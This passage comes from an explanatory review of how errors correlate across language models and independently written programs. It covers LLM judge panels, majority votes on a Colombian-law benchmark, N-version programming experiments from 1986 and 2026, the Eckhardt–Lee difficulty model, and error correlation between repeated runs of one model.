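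The labels are a further complication, because when people split 40 to 35 on an item, a judge that sides with the minority is wrong only by convention. But Kohli found that the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. The judges also shared a bias towards "contradiction", which was the correct label for 16.5% of items but the wrongly predicted label in 51% of the confusions on items that all nine missed. Kohli notes that language models learn this task mainly from benchmark data with the same labels, so shared training data could be responsible.

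The same formula gives panels of people between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. This comparison somewhat favors people, because Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pool for each item. His simulated annotators are therefore independent of one another on any given item, while real annotators may share habits.

### A vote on Colombian law

A test with newer models gave a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access on 305 four-option questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 276 correctly (90.5%), while a majority vote of all 15 models answered 257 correctly (84.3%). Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

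How far 87% exceeds chance depends on how the average is calculated. If 87% is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, the chance level is well above one third. Three failing models that pick at random among three wrong options would average 63%, and a question that only one model fails would always count as 100%.

Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor performance to correlated errors, but weak voters also contributed. The models' accuracies ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, with an average of 74.6%. If 15 models with these accuracies failed independently, at least eight would be right on about 98% of questions, and the vote would easily beat Gemini even with the weak voters. Dependence between the models' errors, including the part that comes from questions that are hard for all of them, therefore lowered the vote's accuracy by about 14 percentage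 points.

The vote scored six points below Gemini, the best model, because dependence between the models' errors removed most of the benefit of voting, and the weaker models could then outvote the stronger ones. Dependence alone would not have caused this loss. If all 15 models were as accurate as Gemini and their errors coincided perfectly, the vote would also score 90.5%. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have been a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know in advance which model was best.

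A vote weighted by accuracy would help separate the two effects. Kohli tried one on his panel and gained at most 0.2 points. But on MNLI his judges' error rates were all between 28% and 36%, which left little for the weights to correct. Weighting might help more on a panel as uneven as the Colombian one.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answer, but that inference is weak because if fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions.

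Faulty questions account for some of the joint failures. Manrique and colleagues inspected the ten hardest questions, where at most one model was correct. Two were about a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Dropping all ten raises the vote to 87.1% and Gemini to between 91.9% and 93.6%, so they do not explain the gap between the two. Faulty questions matter much more for the rarest outcome, in which all 15 models fail. This happened on only five questions, of which one lacked its document, one was ambiguous and one depended on a contested doctrine.

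### Predicting which pairs fail together

An operator might want to predict which models will fail together before having any record of their failures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, by Tieman and Markou, tests whether the style of the models' ordinary writing can predict this. The researchers collected about 190,000 responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared the responses using a file compressor.

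A compressor shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts with patterns in common take up less space together than apart. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

NCD = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

If two texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 together, the distance between them is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. This distance also reflects how often each character occurs. Tieman and Markou therefore scrambled the bytes in every response, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the scrambled distances did not predict.

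They then compared this remainder with the chance-adjusted CWA of the 703 pairs of models on ten separate benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers. The rank correlation was −0.34 after controlling for differences in meaning, the pair's average accuracy and the gap between their accuracies, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in rank left after those controls. The average correlation over the ten benchmarks was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). The correlation was negative on every benchmark, but the intervals for individual benchmarks excluded zero on only four.

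Adjusted CWA averaged 0.167 across the benchmarks in the group of model pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 in the group that wrote least alike. Grouping the pairs by similarity in meaning instead showed almost no difference (0.141 against 0.139). Even the pairs that wrote least alike shared more wrong answers than the adjustment for chance accounts for.

The finding depends on the scrambling step, because the association mildly reverses without it. Tieman and Markou also did not test whether a panel of dissimilar writers votes better. Their method might help an operator shortlist pairs of models, but it does not estimate how often a pair will fail together.

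### Shared errors in judging and screening

When a model judges another model's answer without a reference answer and makes the same mistake, it marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges on HELM overrated models less accurate than themselves, often by more when both came from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they would have got wrong themselves.

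Goel and colleagues looked for the same effect with nine judges and 39 models on 8,707 questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. The judges graded the free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

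Across judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84. Much of this is because better models are both more similar to the judges and more often right. With accuracy held constant, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all nine were statistically significant. The control is imperfect because the models reasoned step by step when answering in free text, but not when answering the multiple-choice questions that measured their accuracy. Goel and colleagues do not claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher scores.

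Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. Even when the employers used different models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if employers chose at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case rejecting them was not an error.

### Do better models err more alike?

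Goel and colleagues tested this on 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average similarity, measured by CAPA, to models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and within the benchmarks' subject categories.

In the regression by Kim and colleagues, stronger models also make the same mistakes more often, but the result depends on the measure. On Hugging Face, the predicted match rate when both models are wrong is 0.45 for two strong models (one standard deviation above average) and 0.39 for two weak ones (one standard deviation below). The predicted unadjusted CWA, which also counts questions that only one model got wrong, is 0.26 for both pairs. On HELM, strong pairs score higher on both measures. CWA tends to fall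 as accuracy rises, so the equal CWA predictions on Hugging Face don't refute the claim that stronger models share more mistakes.

Part of the increase in similarity is unavoidable, because models that guess at random make independent errors. It is harder to explain why similarity would keep rising once models no longer guess at random.

Stronger models may agree more often when they are wrong because the questions they still miss are trickier. Suppose a test has 900 ordinary questions, whose three wrong options are equally tempting, and 100 trap questions, on which one wrong option attracts 80% of wrong answers and the other two attract 10% each. Weak models miss 40% of ordinary questions and 80% of traps, while strong models miss 2% and 50%. On any given question, the models err independently. When both models are wrong, two weak models choose the same option 43% of the time, and two strong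 models 66%. The strong models seem more alike only because most of their errors are on traps.

Faulty answer keys have a similar effect. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same mistake, and this happens more often to good models. Suppose 3% of the keys on a four-option test are wrong and all models err independently. Two models that would each get half the questions right with a correct key give the same answer on 34% of the questions where both are marked wrong. For two models that would each get 90% right, the figure is 73%. CAPA is 0.01 for the weaker pair and 0.19 for the stronger pair, although it would be zero for both with a correct key.

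By contrast, shared training data would be a real common cause if better training on the same text taught several developers' models the same false claims.

| Study | Shared training data | Faulty answer keys | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Estimate effects of shared company and architecture | Use the leaderboards' marks | Acknowledge the problem without adjusting for it |
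| Goel and colleagues | Leave out pairs from the same developer | Use the leaderboard's marks | Compare similarity on easier and harder questions |
| Kohli | Compares pairs within and across families | Uses the majority label of 100 people on three of four tests | Groups items by human disagreement |
| Manrique and colleagues | Check whether similar models share a vendor | Have experts review all questions and inspect the hardest ten | Count how many models answer each question correctly |
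| Tieman and Markou | Do not separate it from other sources of similarity | Use the benchmarks' marks | Adjust for wrong options that attract other models, and control for accuracy |

Goel and colleagues provide the best evidence against the trick-question explanation. They found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, though they describe this analysis as preliminary. Wrong answer keys probably explain little of their trend either. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the larger models they used, scored only 51% on MMLU-Pro questions, and at that accuracy a few wrong keys hardly affect CAPA. This argument does not apply to newer models that score above 90%.

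The other studies add little on this point. Manrique and colleagues found that their strongest models cluster together regardless of vendor, but they measured similarity by how often two models gave the same answer, and accurate models often agree because both are right. Even if their errors were independent, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 would agree on 79% of questions, compared with 40% for the two weakest models. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the average correlation rose from 0.39 to about 0.44, but this removed only two judges.

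The claim that better models err more alike is well supported for the models on these leaderboards in early 2025. The cause remains open because none of the five studies varied the training data, which would require training otherwise similar models on separate collections of text. Better models also don't necessarily fail together more often. Two models that are each wrong on 5% of demands can both be wrong on at most 5%, however similar they are, whereas two independent models that are each wrong on 40% will both be wrong on 16%.

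## Do independently written programs fail independently?

Programs that different people write from the same specification fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Two computer scientists showed this with student programmers in 1986, and two studies from 2026 found the same in AI-written programs. Theory from the 1980s explains that keeping programmers apart is not enough because some inputs are harder than others, and programs tend to fail on the hard ones whoever wrote them. Voting among such programs still prevents many failures, but far fewer than it would if they failed independently.

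### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system takes the majority output. By the 1980s, the Airbus A310 used a two-program form of this method to control its wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if the programs disagreed by too much for too long. Supporters justified the method with the product rule, which implied that two reliable programs would almost never fail on the same input.

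Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 Pascal programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. They were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

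The researchers then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs. Each program produced 241 results per input, and it counted as failing on that input if any result differed from that of a reference program, which had already run several million tests in an earlier experiment. If something unusual appears on the radar every ten minutes, a million such inputs represent about twenty years of use.

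Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average was 702 failures per million inputs. But many of the failures occurred on the same inputs.

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 983,539 |
| 1 | 15,206 |
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

To test independence, Knight and Leveson used the 27 failure rates to calculate how often no program would fail and how often exactly one would if failures were independent. On the remaining inputs, about 126 in a million, two or more programs would fail together. The actual number was 1,255, which is 100 standard deviations higher. Under independence, three or more programs would fail together about once in two million inputs, but they did so 704 times in one million.

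Programs written on different campuses also failed together, so a shared campus doesn't explain the overlap. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Version 20 failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

The researchers found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but at the experiment's limited precision, comparing cosines gave wrong results in borderline cases. Other programmers had to check whether three points lie on a line. This is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but they forgot one of the two cases. That mistake made one program fail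 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

Knight and Leveson ruled out an ambiguous specification as the cause, because an earlier experiment had exposed its flaws and they saw no ambiguity behind the shared faults. They left open the possibility that parts of the problem are hard for everyone, or that compilers and tests catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions, so that a larger share of the surviving faults are common ones.

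### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, disputed the experiment together with his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson answered them around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics called the programming process casual and the testing inadequate, and argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been harder. They added that the 200 tests only screened programs that the students had already tested themselves. They answered the complaint that students are not professionals by pointing out that the UCLA experiments had used students too.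 One of their own participants had more than ten years of professional experience, and his program still failed together with one written by a student with no professional experience.

Another objection was that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was six pages long, while a later UCLA experiment on flight control used a 64-page one. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left programmers less freedom to differ.

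The critics also claimed to have obtained different results. In the flight-control experiment, only one pair of the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson pointed out that this count does not measure joint failure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which Kelly himself took part, did test for independence and also rejected it.

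Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most programs were wrong, even if the wrong outputs differed and so produced no majority. They replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. The right definition of failure depends on the use. Swedish railway engineers had the signals turn red when their two programs disagreed, but an aircraft in the middle of a landing has no comparable safe state.

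Later evidence partly supports the critics' argument about the development process. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports that flawed specifications were the main source of common faults in most early experiments. In one study of three reactor-protection programs, the specification accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found, but for 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. A flight-control experiment with a stricter process produced 12 programs, 11 of which had no known faults after two rounds of acceptance tests. Better development can therefore remove many common faults, but this doesn't show that the remaining failures are independent. The main limitation of the 1986 experiment, acknowledged in the original paper, is that it used a single small problem.

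### Why varying difficulty is enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that independently written programs fail independently only under an unlikely condition.

Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them that fails on x. This is the *difficulty function*. If we pick two programs at random, each fails on x with probability θ(x). Because their authors worked separately, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². To find how often this happens in use, we average over the inputs that the system meets. If μ is the average of θ, then

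P(one program fails) = E[θ] = μ

P(both programs fail) = E[θ²] = μ² + Var(θ)

If the two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability μ². The variance of θ is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and the probability that both fail is higher than μ², even if the programmers have never met and share no tools or training.

In the table below, a single program always fails on 1% of inputs, and only the spread of difficulty changes.

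| Difficulty | Both of two fail | B fails, given that A fails | ρ | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.01 on every input | 0.0001 | 1% | 0 | 0.0003 |
| θ = 0.5 on 2% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.005 | 50% | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| θ = 1 on 1% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.01 | 100% | 1 | 0.01 |

In the middle case the correlation is only 0.49, but voting doesn't help, because on the hard inputs a majority of three fails half the time, just as each program does. Where θ is above 0.5, voting makes failure more likely. At θ = 0.6, a majority of three fails 65% of the time, and larger panels fail even more often. Whether voting helps therefore depends on how much of the failure probability comes from inputs on which most programs fail.

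Even moderate variation in difficulty between inputs can greatly increase the number of programs a vote needs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a program fails on 2 in 10,000 inputs on average, and no input causes more than a tenth of all programs to fail. The vote needs 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, while the independence formula predicts that five would be enough. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the difficulty distribution for this example because nobody had measured one.

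In the 1986 data, a randomly chosen pair of the 27 programs failed together on 13 inputs in a million, while μ² is 0.5 in a million. The difference, 12.5 in a million, is a rough estimate of the variance of θ, so θ has a standard deviation of about 0.0035, five times its mean.

The result concerns averages over randomly chosen programs, so two particular programs may still fail on entirely different inputs. A high θ(x) also doesn't have to mean that x is difficult in the ordinary sense. Bishop describes *error masking*, in which some inputs reveal mistakes that others hide. Suppose a program should output "true" if any of several conditions holds. A program that misjudges one condition still gives the right output whenever another condition holds. If the other conditions are all false on 1% of inputs, and two programs independently misjudge the remaining condition 10% of the time, each program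 gives the wrong output on 0.1% of inputs. Both are wrong on 0.01% of inputs, which is 100 times the rate for independent failures.

Bishop notes that the launch problem contains many conditions of this kind and could be close to a worst case for masking. But masking isn't necessary for joint failure. The 20 programs in the NASA study processed motion-sensor readings, a task with few opportunities for masking, and their failures were still dependent.

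### Forcing programs to differ

If two programs come from different development methods, the inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. With separate difficulty functions for methods A and B,

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = μ_A μ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so programs from different methods can in theory fail together less often than independent ones.

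Suppose that programs from method A fail half the time on a certain 2% of inputs, programs from method B fail half the time on a different 2%, and neither fails anywhere else. Then a program from A and a program from B never fail together. If instead half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the two programs fail together on 0.25% of inputs. That is half the rate for two programs from the same method, but 25 times the rate for independent failures. The two methods could share at most 2% of their hard inputs and still do as well as programs that fail independently.

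Mixing methods is still a fairly safe choice. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, a mixed pair cannot fail together more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. But if A is known to be much better, two A programs may be safer than one of each.

Negative dependence also occurs in practice. Bishop describes an experiment that switched individual faults on and off in reactor shutdown programs and measured how often each pair of faults caused a joint failure. The rates ranged from far above the independent rate to far below it. In some pairs, one fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0, so the two programs could never be wrong at the same time, but this was luck. Most of the pairs with strong positive dependence came from known problems in the programs' shared specification.

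### What voting gains without independence

Voting among multiple versions of a program can bring useful gains even if their failures are dependent. Les Hatton argued this in his 1997 article *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version*, according to Ron and colleagues, who repeated the launch experiment in 2026.

The 1986 data support this. On average, a single program failed on 702 inputs in a million and a majority of three failed on 37, or 19 times fewer. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed on about 640 times fewer. The size of the gain is less clear for the NASA programs. Bishop reports that an average group of three failed only four times less often than a single program, while the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a factor of about 30.

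Hatton's title also raises the question of what else the money could buy. Knight and Leveson complained that almost none of the university experiments had compared N-version programming with spending the same effort on better testing or formal verification of a single program. AI changes that comparison by making additional programs much cheaper.

### The launch problem, with AI as the programmer

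Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems that write and test code. They gave the original specification to 23 models, run through five coding tools (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), and asked each model for one program in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-test screening. Of the rest, 12 produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave wrong output.

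On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while independence predicts 115. The published figures imply that 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and 16 of these failed on no others. Two other programs failed together on another ten inputs, and one failed only on inputs where no other program did. Dependence is much stronger than in 1986 if we count the pairs of programs that failed together. The excess over independence is smaller than in 1986 if we count inputs, because each input counts once whether two programs fail on it or eighteen.

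| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures per million, single program | 702 | 387 |
| Joint failures per million, random pair | 13 | 57 |
| Probability that a second program fails, given that the first has | 2% | 15% |
| Failures per million, majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if these programs failed independently | 1.1 | 0.3 |

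On average, a single program written by a coding agent failed about half as often as one written by a student, but a majority of three agent programs failed more than three times as often as a majority of three student programs.

The most common mistake was in two of the 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, these programs wrongly report that the points don't fit.

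Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems fair for a smaller group of failures. The specification leaves open which of two equivalent angles to compare, and limited precision makes the results differ, though Knight and Leveson blamed a very similar fault on the programmers' weak grasp of numerical analysis. But the circle mistake is an error in geometry, and a clearer specification would have prevented it only by warning against it.

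Using different tools or languages helped little. Among programs that failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools and 55% of pairs in different languages. One possible reason is that the models learned the same shortcut from the same training text. The launch problem has been public for decades, so some models may also have seen solutions to it. The experiment can't test either explanation.

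Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful strategy, because voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of all possible groups of three never failed. Both figures need qualifying. One program failed 10,469 times, which was more than half of all the failures, and without it voting reduces the average only from 173 to 123. Of the 11,844 groups that never failed, 10,296 contained at least two programs that never failed individually. Voting protected well against a single bad program but did little about a mistake that 18 of the 48 programs shared. On the 419 inputs that triggered this mistake, a random program fails 38% of the time and a majority of three fails 31% of the time.

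The study used one specification and one program for each combination of tool, model and language, so generating the programs again could give different numbers. It also misreports two figures from the 1986 experiment, though neither error affects its results. It counts 24 student programs that failed at least once, but the original table shows 21, and it gives the threshold of the significance test as 2.576 instead of 2.33.

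### Twelve models and 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 problems from programming contests instead of a single problem. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-OSS-120b, wrote solutions in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. Each prompt gave a plain instruction, asked for step-by-step reasoning or asked for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination of model, problem, language and prompt produced about 200,000 programs.

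The researchers excluded problems that almost all or almost none of the earlier AI programs could solve, since these show little about how failures overlap. They also discarded the 41% of new programs that failed three basic tests. Another 40% passed every test. The data on joint failure came from the remaining 19%, which failed some of the later tests.

For each pair of programs, the researchers compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, the expected number of shared failures is F₁F₂/T. Subtracting this from the observed number and dividing by the standard deviation gives a score that averages zero if the programs fail independently. For example, if two programs fail the same three of ten tests, the expected number is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.7, so the score is (3 − 0.9)/0.7 = 3.

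The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and an average of 66% of pairs per problem overlapped significantly more than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the score rose to 3.39 and the share to 72%. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures coincide more under difficult conditions, which would matter a great deal for rare inputs. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the score grows with the number of tests, T, and each problem had about 21 edge cases but only ten ordinary tests. The score equals the Pearson correlation multiplied by √(T − 1), so the two averages correspond to correlations of roughly 0.68 and 0.77, a much smaller increase.

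The researchers acknowledge that the score also treats all tests as equally hard. Differences in difficulty therefore count as dependence, as they do in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The score is suited to estimating how often redundant programs will fail together, but dependence in this sense doesn't show that the programs contain the same mistake.

Changing the model did more to separate failures than changing the language, and changing the prompt did almost nothing. The lowest average score for any two models was 0.80, for GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and weaker models had the most in common. This seems to contradict the leaderboard studies, in which stronger models made more similar errors, but those studies compared models' answers, while this one compared which tests imperfect programs failed. Weak models also shared simple mistakes that strong ones avoided. In one group of 254 programs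 that ran out of time, 209 came from four models.

Voting raised reliability, the chance of passing every test for a problem, only slightly, from an average of 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. The 0.88 figure is hard to reconcile with the study's own counts, in which only about 68% of the programs that survived the screening passed every test. The researchers also calculated how much of the gain expected if programs failed independently was achieved by each kind of group.

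| Programs in the group | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different prompts | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

No combination did better than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98, and the best pairing, which added programs from GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. The judging panels and the vote on Colombian law had similar difficulty beating their best member.

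Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independence because their specifications are clear. They list ambiguous specifications among the causes of the joint failures in 1986, but Knight and Leveson had explicitly rejected that explanation. Small, well-defined problems may also give programmers less room to choose different designs, as Avizienis argued about the launch problem, so larger systems could be either more or less diverse.

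The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault, which different tests exposed in different programs. The task was to decide from the layout of a grid whether certain values were connected, and several programs looked only at overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions. Programs can therefore show a low correlation on a limited set of tests and still share a fault that would make them fail together much more often on other inputs.

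## How correlated are identical copies of one model?

Identical copies of a model tend to fail on the same inputs. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the correlation between the errors of two runs of one model on the same question was usually between 0.5 and 0.9. It was lower between two different models in both studies that compared them. These figures apply only to copies that receive the same input. Copies that work for different users can fail together when something triggers the same mistake in many of them, or when an update or outage affects every copy at once.

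### Three situations

| Situation | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Copies receive the same input | Three instances vote on one invoice | How often repeated runs on one input fail together |
| Copies receive different inputs that share a trigger | A new tax form reaches thousands of users in one week | How much the number of failures per day varies |
| One change affects all copies | A defective update, an outage or a corrupted database | How often such changes happen, how many copies each one reaches and how long it lasts |

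The same flaw can produce strong dependence in one situation and none in another. Suppose a model always misreads a certain style of handwriting, which appears on one invoice in 1,000. If three copies read the same invoice, they always fail together. If they read different, randomly chosen invoices, their failures are independent, because the invoice one copy gets doesn't affect what the others get. The failures are no longer independent if a supplier with this handwriting sends 500 invoices on one day.

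### Copies that receive the same input

For a single model, the difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a fresh run fails on input x. If μ is the average failure rate, two runs both fail with probability μ² + Var(θ), as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs. Subtracting μ² and dividing by the variance of one error indicator gives the error correlation:

ρ = Var(θ) / [μ(1 − μ)]

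If decoding is deterministic, every copy gives the same output for the same input, so θ(x) is always 0 or 1. Its variance is then μ(1 − μ), and ρ is 1. Sampling lowers the correlation only if θ(x) is strictly between 0 and 1 for some inputs. If the model always fails on an input, all its copies still fail on it together under sampling.

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, is the classic example of identical copies failing together deterministically. The rocket had two inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, running identical software. About 37 seconds after ignition, a number related to horizontal velocity became too large for the software to convert to a 16-bit format. According to the official inquiry board, the standby unit shut down for this reason, and the active unit did the same within 72 milliseconds. The rocket veered off course and broke up. The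 software came from Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept the number in range, so no amount of testing on Ariane 4 flight data would have revealed the joint failure.

Language models are seldom fully deterministic, even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of one). *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) attributes much of the remaining variation to servers that process several users' requests in one batch. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these rounding differences matter for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and are negligible near 0 or 1. They can therefore change which token the model picks when the choice is close, but will rarely correct a mistake the model makes with confidence.

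A small experiment in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows both patterns. Three models each read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals from saved web pages, ten times per chemical. At temperature 0, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on seven of its ten runs for one chemical and never failed on the other eight. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, failed on all ten runs for three chemicals and on none for the other six.

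### Estimating the correlation from repeated runs

To estimate ρ, one runs the model R times on each of N inputs and records the share of runs that fail on each input, p̂. The variation in the results has a part within inputs, from the randomness of individual runs, and a part between inputs, from differences in difficulty:

within = average of p̂(1 − p̂) × R / (R − 1)

between = variance of p̂ across inputs − within / R

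ρ = between / (between + within)

Statisticians call this ratio the *intraclass correlation*. For wrong/right results it estimates the Pearson correlation between two runs on the same input.

Suppose we run a model five times on each of ten inputs, and it never fails on seven of them but fails two, three and five times on the other three. Its failure rate is 20% of runs.

1. The values of p̂(1 − p̂) are 0.24, 0.24 and eight zeros. Their average is 0.048, and multiplying by 5/4 gives a within part of 0.06.
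2. The variance of the ten shares is 0.124. Subtracting 0.06/5 leaves a between part of 0.112.
3. The correlation is 0.112 / (0.112 + 0.06), or 0.65.

The second step needs the subtraction because chance alone makes the shares differ, even if all inputs are equally hard. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that omits the subtraction. Its estimate for GPT-4o on the hardest questions of GAIA, a test for agents that use tools, fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64. Run-to-run noise left in the estimate would produce a decline of about that size.

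Once there are a few runs per input, adding inputs usually helps more than adding runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, estimated ρ from half of their 99 programming problems and checked it against the other half. The typical error was about 0.10 with two runs per problem and 0.08 with all five, so most of it came from the choice of problems. Repeated runs are also weak evidence about the failure rate. Tunctürk and colleagues note that their 267 usable calls are equivalent to between 9 and 267 independent demands. When they counted chemicals instead of calls, the upper end of their range for the best model's failure rate rose from 3.6% to 33.5%.

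The method also assumes that runs are independent once the input is fixed. This assumption can fail if some runs share a condition that others don't. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested it in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. After they subtracted each question's average error, the remaining errors of instances in the same team still had a correlation of up to 0.65 for one model, because some teams had received a different version of the prompt. Once they allowed for differences between batches of runs, the correlation was close to zero for every model.

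### What repeated runs have shown

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared copies with different models most directly. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, he drew nine answers per question from the best model in his pool and compared them with answers from six models of similar accuracy (74% to 86.5%). Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each programming problem, at a low temperature of 0.3. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times per question on GAIA and on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 open models to estimate unfamiliar quantities and measured each error in orders of magnitude, so their correlations concern the size and direction of errors.

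| Study | Questions | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | MMLU-Pro | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 99 programming problems | 0.59 to 0.95, median 0.74 | not measured |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | 165 from GAIA | 0.30 to 0.77 | not measured |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | 50 from FRAMES | 0.50 to 0.74 | not measured |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 529 estimates | 0.91 (size of error) | 0.59 (size of error) |

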